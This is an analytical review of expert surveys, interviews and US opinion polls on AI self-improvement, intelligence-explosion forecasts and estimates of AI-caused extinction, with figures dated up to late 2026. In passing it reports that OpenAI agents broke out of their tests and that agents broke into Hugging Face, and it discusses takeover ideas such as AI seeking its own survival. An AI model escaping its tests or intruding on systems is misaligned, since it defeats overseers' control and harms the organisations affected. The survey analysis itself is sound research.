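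The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI was already beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would get that good, and much less about what would follow.

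The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences of AI progress than about its speed. The survey listed four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, more than thirty times the superforecasters', which was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. In their written reasons, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

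Eighteen people are too few to represent a profession, and METR called the results only suggestive. Three of the eight experts had neither an advanced degree in a relevant field nor research experience in machine learning. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the finding covers one company and uses a different measure of progress.

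A larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the November and December 2025 round, which was about AI improving AI. The questions covered things that an intelligence explosion should affect and that anyone can check later, such as test scores, hiring and the number of data centres, but not the probability of an explosion itself.

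One question concerned a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years early. The test had only fifteen problems, though, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2 had added just two. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests, according to a September 2025 paper by the Forecasting Research Institute.

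Other answers from the same round imply fast growth but no explosion. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, and the world's largest data centres to have about 2.6 times their 2024 capacity. Experts gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with no more than five staff would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032. If AI could do the work of thousands of researchers in 2027, that 5% would look much too low. But a takeoff could begin inside an AI company well before it affected other companies' valuations, so these measures would be slow to show it.

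### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys usually record experts' numerical answers but not the reasoning behind them. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about AI that does AI research. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

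Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would make the other risks worse. One company researcher called it "a superset worry". Seventeen transcripts include the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six people worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lasting lead, and another common worry was that researchers would become irrelevant. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

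Not everyone who was concerned about automated research believed in an explosion. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about the supply of chips. One company researcher thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and objected to treating it as something that somebody will suddenly get working one day. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Anthropic's tests in 2026 are consistent with this, since Claude did well at running experiments and worse at choosing what to aim for.

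Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected large obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. People at the companies said they discussed recursive improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it, but a doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China reported that people there also thought an explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications.

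The interviewees offered several explanations for this gap, which could all be true at once. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched the technology improve for years and had seen one objection after another proved wrong. Professors pointed to a culture that rewards criticism, and the field does have a long history of broken promises. Some participants thought that committed believers leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies gain from exaggerating to investors. METR's later estimate for Anthropic fits what the company researchers expected, but many of the doubters had questioned whether there would be an explosion, not whether there would be a speedup.

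The interviews are better evidence of why people hold their views than of how many hold them. The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improvement or thought hard about it, and they made no claim about a consensus. The counts are also rough, since Field worked out the themes alone and Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories for the charts. According to the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants expected the strongest research systems to stay increasingly inside companies or governments. According to the main text, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal.

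### Estimates of catastrophe

Experts gave opinions on machine takeover long before the term p(doom) existed. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to his summary, which Müller and Bostrom quote, about half of those who answered his question on the risk of an eventual machine takeover called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

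Recent medians range from well under 1% to 25%:

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2,704 published AI researchers | 2023 | Human-level AI turns out extremely badly in the long run (e.g. extinction) | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

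The outcomes in the table differ. Respondents to the third question were asked to assume that human-level AI exists, which raises the figure, and were given no end date. The last question includes disempowerment and isn't limited to AI, so a respondent who feared nuclear war would have counted that too. Even so, these differences probably don't explain most of the gap, which is more than sixtyfold. The last group consists largely of people who chose careers in reducing these risks.

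Those 59 people attended an invitation-only summit in February 2026 and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their risk estimates ran from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of an AI with the wrong goals, and strongly towards spending more to prevent people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of an AI with the wrong goals.

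Respondents to the 2023 survey of published researchers disagreed nearly as much, which the median doesn't show. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 9%, and 38% of them put it at 10% or more. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but almost half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Many experts are therefore neither confident nor hopeless, and a newspaper could truthfully describe the same people as optimistic or as alarmed.

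### How the wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving random groups of respondents different versions of a question. Some gave the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. The gap was even larger between questions about automating every task and automating every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

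Answers to three versions of the question about extinction were more consistent, with 41% to 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The share was highest, at 51%, for the version that limited the cause to humans being unable to control AI. It was 47% for the version without that limit, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. With random groups of this size, the four-point gap could be due to chance, or it could mean that a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine.

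As a warning, Grace and colleagues cite a study of college graduates in which estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People gave far lower numbers if they had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers know more about probability and about AI, so they may be less easily swayed, but how much less is unknown. A median of 5% is therefore good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk, but weaker evidence that they believe it is 5% rather than 1%.

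According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question instead of asking for probabilities. In answer to "What worries you most about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The team argued that such answers are useful for showing how the people closest to the technology see its risks, not for predicting the future.

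This result is mostly compatible with the 2023 survey, in which more than a third of researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. The open question measures how readily people name an issue without a prompt, while respondents to the 2023 survey estimated the probability of an outcome named in the question. Someone can give a 10% chance to a catastrophe decades away and still worry most about fake videos. The 2023 respondents seem to have felt much the same. When Grace and colleagues showed them eleven possible problems, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other item.

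The 3% figure shows that extinction isn't the main worry of most researchers. The other 97% may also be concerned about it, since each person had to say what worried them most. The 2023 figures alone could easily have given the impression that fear was widespread in the profession.

### Who answers

*Thousands of AI Authors* drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell complained that the sample left out the main venues for work on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work, and suspected that the people who reply are more junior or keener to make their views known. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that most people who answer such surveys aren't carrying out a careful risk analysis.

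Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so Mitchell's worry is reasonable. Grace and colleagues respond to several parts of it in the published paper. They paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about AI risk. They also compared response rates across groups and found most were similar. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, a share that would be higher if activists had filled the sample. Senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes.

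These checks make a large bias less likely but can't exclude it, because nobody can compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't. Critics have also noted that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on reducing that risk, funded the survey. Funders' interests can affect which questions a survey includes even if they don't affect the answers.

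Dietterich's criticism is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely accept it. They write that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the large effects of question wording are evidence against the accuracy of any single answer. They add that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. But averaging cancels out errors only when they point in different directions, and the forecasting institute's results suggest that experts have often erred in the same direction, by expecting too little progress in AI.

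Selection was a bigger problem at the February 2026 summit. One critic argued that the organisers had partly selected for guests who already shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the results showed a wide range of views. Both seem right. The poll can be used to compare views within that circle, but its 25% figure can't be used to estimate what AI researchers think.

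### What experts want to happen

Few surveys have asked experts about despair or complacency, but several have asked what they want to happen. In 2023, 70% of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that society should give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. People who had despaired would have little reason to want more safety research.

Some answers were closer to complacency. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about a well-known worry about advanced AI, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other AI problems. But respondents didn't generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other things.

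Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar mixture of views among 111 AI experts. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. These experts may think that worrying about AGI can wait, but that researchers should be concerned about other catastrophic risks, which include harms from much weaker systems.

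Experts were close to evenly divided on the pace of development until recently. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% said faster progress would, and 27% said the current speed would. In Field's sample, 51% wanted people to build AGI soon or as fast as possible, and 49% wanted it eventually but not soon, or never. Another survey, which Tech Brew (2025) covered in April, found that four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AGI as fast as possible and 29% supported it.

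About half of the researchers in that last survey thought AGI was inevitable, and they were more likely than others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Kurzweil also combined a belief in inevitability with optimism. The survey doesn't show whether believing AGI was inevitable made researchers more optimistic or whether their optimism made them more likely to believe it.

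By November 2026 more AI researchers seemed to favour slowing down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of those in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, meaning work on the most powerful models. The comparison with 2023 is weak because the earlier question was about global AI progress as a whole and offered the current speed as an option. Most AI researchers don't build frontier models, so slowing that work would affect them less than slowing the entire field. Still, some may have changed their minds after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their tests.

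Officials may face the same decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed people who work in national security for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). It reasoned that what decision-makers believe AI can do matters as much as what it can actually do. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This seems to mean that most of them thought the risk was already at least as high as they would accept to stay ahead. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, which its lead author was sure would have influenced the results.

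Experts who agree that something should be done disagree about what to do. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split over "red lines", limits on self-improving AI that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if crossed. One feared that a limit set too early would block useful work and that a limit set too late would be useless. A forecaster said that the more precisely people define a limit, the less it has to do with the danger they are worried about. Almost all the interviewees preferred rules that would make companies report what their systems can do.

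### Does knowledge cause worry?

Experts who know more about the arguments for AI risk tend to be more worried. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. To study this link directly, Field emailed 1,090 people and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. About 10% replied. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% of those who replied knew it well or fairly well.

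Experts in one survey fell into two clusters of belief. Those in the first saw AI as a tool that its users can control, thought that others overstated the catastrophic risks, and wanted AGI sooner. Those in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and favoured more caution. Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to see AI as a mere tool. For example, some were familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of these, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the other respondents.

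Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but his correlations give that conclusion only weak support. The largest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people can simply turn AI off, was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in respondents' answers. Knowing about the "alignment problem", the most familiar of the four ideas, was almost unrelated to any of the beliefs. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and their answers probably strengthened the correlations.

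The link could also run the other way. A researcher who is already worried has a reason to read about AI risk and perhaps to change jobs, while one who finds the idea silly may never learn its vocabulary. One of Field's four terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", was Yudkowsky's name for his proposal about what an AI should aim for, and few people come across it by chance. Knowing the term may be a better sign that someone has spent time among worried people than that they have weighed the evidence. They could have picked up both the knowledge and the worry from friends and colleagues.

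Field's survey included a small experiment in which he randomly gave participants one of four short texts and measured their opinions before and after. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers of the warnings reacted much like readers of the news article.

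The warnings would probably have had a larger effect if scepticism came mainly from a lack of information. But only 87 people reached the final questions, so each text had about twenty readers, too few to detect a modest effect. The result is evidence against the idea that experts change their minds as soon as they hear the argument. It leaves open whether long exposure persuades them, since a few minutes of reading is very different from years of working on a subject.

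Sceptics can also attribute the other side's view to ignorance. In the 2023 survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Each side is partly right about what the other hasn't studied. Field's most worried respondents, for example, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did.

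Following the same people over time could help researchers tell whether learning about AI risk causes worry or worry causes learning. If learning causes worry, people who start reading about AI risk for an unrelated reason, such as a compulsory course, should become more worried afterwards. If worry causes learning, people should become worried before they start reading. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already surveys its members every month, and could test this by also asking what they have read.

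## What opinion polls show about the public

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. In polls from October 2025 to September 2026, the share who thought AI might end humanity, or worried that it would, ranged from about a quarter to almost three quarters, largely because the questions differed. Far fewer people count AI among the issues that matter most to them. Few pollsters ask about a fast takeoff itself, so how much it contributes to the fear must be inferred from answers to other questions.

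### When people expect superintelligence

In its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked the US public how many years away three kinds of AI were. The median answers were two years for artificial general intelligence, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. AI researchers surveyed the same year gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

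Taken literally, the two equal medians would leave no time for a takeoff, but many respondents were probably guessing what the terms meant from how they sounded. The institute deliberately left the terms undefined, and respondents may not have known that a "superintelligence" is meant to be far beyond a "human-level" machine. They also put general intelligence three years before human-level AI, although researchers use the two terms for much the same thing.

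The Future of Life Institute defined its terms when it surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. These forecasts are about three years apart, which is too long for a fast takeoff. But the institute didn't ask respondents about the gap, and some may not have considered how their two answers related. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, and it describes 49% as a majority in its summary.

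More concrete questions give a very different picture. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens between 31 March and 2 April and asked how AI compared with people who do various things professionally, both now and a decade from now. These are the shares who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals:

| Ability | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
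| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Anyone who expected an intelligence explosion within ten years would expect AI to be better at all four abilities by then, but most respondents didn't. They expected hardly any change in software and research, the two abilities AI would need to improve itself. Yet 54% of the same sample said AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. People seem able to accept superhuman AI as a general idea without applying it to any particular job.

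### Extinction questions before and after September 2026

In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and the heads of several leading AI companies then backed slower development. Polls published afterwards seemed to show that fear had risen sharply.

Five polls from that month and the year before it asked about the end of humanity in different ways. YouGov and the Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked how concerned people were. Yahoo News asked how likely that outcome was, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* on the anonymous blog SmarterArticles (2026). So did the magazine The Argument, whose director of political data presents its survey in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Politico asked how great the risk was, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans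 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Poll | Date | Outcome in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, 1,099 citizens | 31 March – 2 April 2026 | AI causes "the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% somewhat or very concerned |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | 29 May – 3 June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
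| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September 2026 | Advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, US adults | Published 30 September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Much of the difference between these polls comes from their wording, so the last three rows don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer. The Yahoo News poll, taken eleven months before the September warnings, also produced a figure almost twice The Argument's. The Argument counted only respondents who thought extinction likely, whereas Politico's 63% includes 26% who saw only a moderate risk. Quinnipiac asked about the mildest outcome, since something can potentially threaten human survival without being at all likely to end it.

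Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely and tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. People's concern about an event depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely they think it is.

In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes these people as fatalistic and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. But fatalism also requires believing that nothing can be done, and the published results don't show whether the 17% believed that. The question also set no deadline, so respondents could have meant a distant century.

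### Questions that pollsters repeated

Repeating the same question is the best way to tell a change in opinion from a change in wording. Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to the research website Our World in Data, but several short series exist. YouGov first asked its question about the end of the human race in 2023, when it polled 20,810 adults, and the marketing site MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, including in its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported on a similar question asked by Bentley University and Gallup. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks anger.

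| Answer | Results |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in 2023, 36% in late 2024, 37% in March 2025, 45% in spring 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31% in 2025, almost 40% in 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024, 30% in August 2026 |

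Americans clearly became more negative about AI in the year or two before September 2026. Fear of extinction rose too, but by that spring it had only returned to its 2023 level.

Quinnipiac's is the only one of these questions asked both before and after the September warnings. The fall from 55% to 53% is well within the margin of error (3.3 points in March), so the warnings had no visible effect on how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. They could still have raised the fear of extinction, since people can take that risk more seriously without expecting their daily lives to get worse. SmarterArticles says that September "did move the numbers", but it compares polls that asked different questions. Whether the fear of extinction rose, and by how much, is unknown.

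On a repeated poll question, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had access to the arguments about superintelligence, so the gap suggests that some people base their view of AI risk partly on their party or the news they follow. The gap is still much smaller than on many American political issues. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris voters.

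### "Too fast" and "pause"

The proportion of Americans who think AI is moving too fast looks stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, put it at 64% in late September.

The two figures are hard to compare because 16% of people in Pew's survey said they weren't sure, whereas nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents chose "too fast", "too slow" or "about right". Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly", so the proportion could have fallen or risen between the two polls. The AIMS survey of 2023 is a better comparison with Pew's because it also recorded uncertain answers. About 60% of its respondents with a definite view said "too fast", so the proportion probably grew between 2023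 and early 2026. In May, between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, another survey found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

None of these questions defines "too fast". A person might mean that AI could escape human control within a year, or that their employer brought in a chatbot before anyone had tested it.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and developing it further for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose further development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted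 them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing over stopping. Many of the people who choose a pause over continued development would probably accept something weaker.

People also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, which should leave at most 29% against it. But when asked instead whether they opposed it, 37% said they did.

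### What people are afraid of

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone can fear both, and a plague that people engineered with AI would also threaten human survival, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many fear that AI will escape human control.

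The 33% doesn't measure how many people fear a fast takeoff either. Some of that 33% may have been thinking of much weaker systems, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Some people who fear a fast takeoff may have chosen human misuse instead, because they expect the first company or government with a superintelligence to use it to seize power.

When YouGov asked about specific harms from AI in the spring, far more people were concerned about nearly all the others than about human extinction. Deepfakes and the loss of privacy each worried 81%, a decline of human oversight in decision-making worried 80%, and the replacement of jobs worried 76%. Even the least worrying of these harms, the reinforcement of social biases, concerned 65%, compared with 45% for the end of the human race. The concern about human oversight may include some fear of losing control to a superintelligence,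 but it also covers everyday automated decisions, such as a computer rejecting a mortgage application.

People see AI as more dangerous for society than for themselves. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025. In it, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. If respondents had mainly been thinking of extinction, the three figures should have been close, because extinction would kill them too. The gap suggests that most had in mind harms that fall on some people and spare others, such as unemployment or fraud. Some may also have been optimistic about their own luck, as people often are about illness and accidents.

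The fears people report depend partly on whether a survey lists them. When the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power ranked highest. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which collected responses from more than 10,000 Americans between April and August, let people say in their own words why they thought AI was unsafe. The main reasons they gave were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Surveys of AI researchers showed the same contrast between prompted and unprompted answers.

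People can oppose superintelligence without fearing a catastrophe. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey of just over 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked about futures that AI companies present as successes. A world without work put off 65% of respondents, and 59% didn't want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. Most respondents (58%) said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Some of them may expect AI to kill everyone, but others may simply want to keep having a job and a vote that counts.

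Fear of runaway self-improvement probably makes up only a small part of the public's worry about AI. Few people mention it unprompted, and YouGov's respondents expected AI to be barely better at research in 2036 than in 2026. Pollsters could easily test this directly by asking how long AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it, and then checking whether people who say "less than a year" are more afraid than the rest.

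These polls cover only Americans, and their results may not hold elsewhere, because general attitudes to AI differ greatly between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. However, Ipsos's online samples in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, and people can like AI products and still fear superintelligence.

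### Concern without action

The Argument's poll from early June shows most clearly that voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. In that poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. AI was a top issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction and about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes these percentages approximate, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity apparently made very little difference to whether a voter considered it a priority.

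SmarterArticles also points out that AI wasn't among the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026. This is weak evidence, because Gallup chose the list and respondents couldn't add to it. An open question about the country's most important problem would be a better test of salience.

People are using AI more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% had used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. People who use AI often don't seem to be less worried about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, almost the same as the share of all Americans.

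Protests have been small. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign group PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. On 5 October, a month after the warnings, "a small group" held signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, according to a photo caption in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

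Protest turnout is a crude measure of public concern, so it is weak support for SmarterArticles' conclusion that "nothing happened" after the September warnings. Most people with strong political views never march, and a young movement has few organisers to bring them out. PauseAI's British director said each of its protests had been bigger than the last. Many more people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence than joined protests, although signing takes much less time than marching.

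Many Americans oppose AI where it affects them locally. In March, 65% told Quinnipiac that they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and in October Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become prominent in major election races. When Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list didn't include the danger of more powerful AI, so the poll can't show whether that was also a reason.

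### Why so few people act

Many of these opinions may be shallow. When a pollster asks whether AI might destroy humanity, a person who has never considered it might pick an answer that sounds sensible. This would explain why the results vary so much with the wording, and why expecting extinction has so little effect on people's priorities. Discussing The Argument's poll, Jain and a colleague suggest that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI's effects in their own lives. They found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose it in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

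In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents judged their own knowledge, and the question was about AI in general, but one would expect the opposite pattern if concern came mainly from people who had never thought about the subject.

People may also be frightened and think they can't do anything. In September, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party, so a voter who wants AI to slow down may not know whom to vote for. The Future of Life Institute's full report (2025) refers to the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI. Only 5% of its respondents wanted companies to develop such systems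 as quickly as possible, but about half expected quick development with minimal safeguards.

This fits Witte's account of people who see a serious threat and no effective response to it. But people can distrust politicians without feeling powerless, and for some, distrust is a reason to protest. None of these polls asked whether respondents believed they could do anything to reduce the risk. If people don't act because they think nothing they do would help, then among those who expect extinction, people who think a phone call to their representative might help should be much more active than people who don't.

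A third possibility is that people are behaving reasonably. The Argument let voters choose only two issues, and someone who can't afford their rent may leave out AI while still caring about it, so "don't care" in the poll's title overstates the result. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down I-35 day and night. It is reasonable for him to worry more about his job than about a superintelligence that may never exist. Giving up a chatbot would also do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so continued use is poor evidence that people don't mean what they tell pollsters.

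This explanation works better for someone who gives extinction a 1% chance than for the 27% who called it likely. Anyone who really expects AI to kill their children has a strong reason to worry about it more than the price of petrol, even if they can do little about it. Shallow opinions or a feeling of powerlessness seem more plausible explanations for the 27%, but the polls don't show which is more common.

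Jain compares public concern about AI with opinion on abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. A visible disaster could quickly turn AI into a major political issue if concern about it is shallow in the same way, but if people feel powerless, a disaster might frighten them further without giving them anything to do.

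## What experiments show about warnings

Polls of existing opinion can't show how a warning affects people, so researchers warn some people and not others, or question the same people before and after they hear a warning. In most of these studies, people became somewhat more concerned about AI. Researchers have seldom checked whether anyone acted on that concern or whether it lasted.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

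Some critics think warnings about superintelligence do damage even if they are true, because they draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

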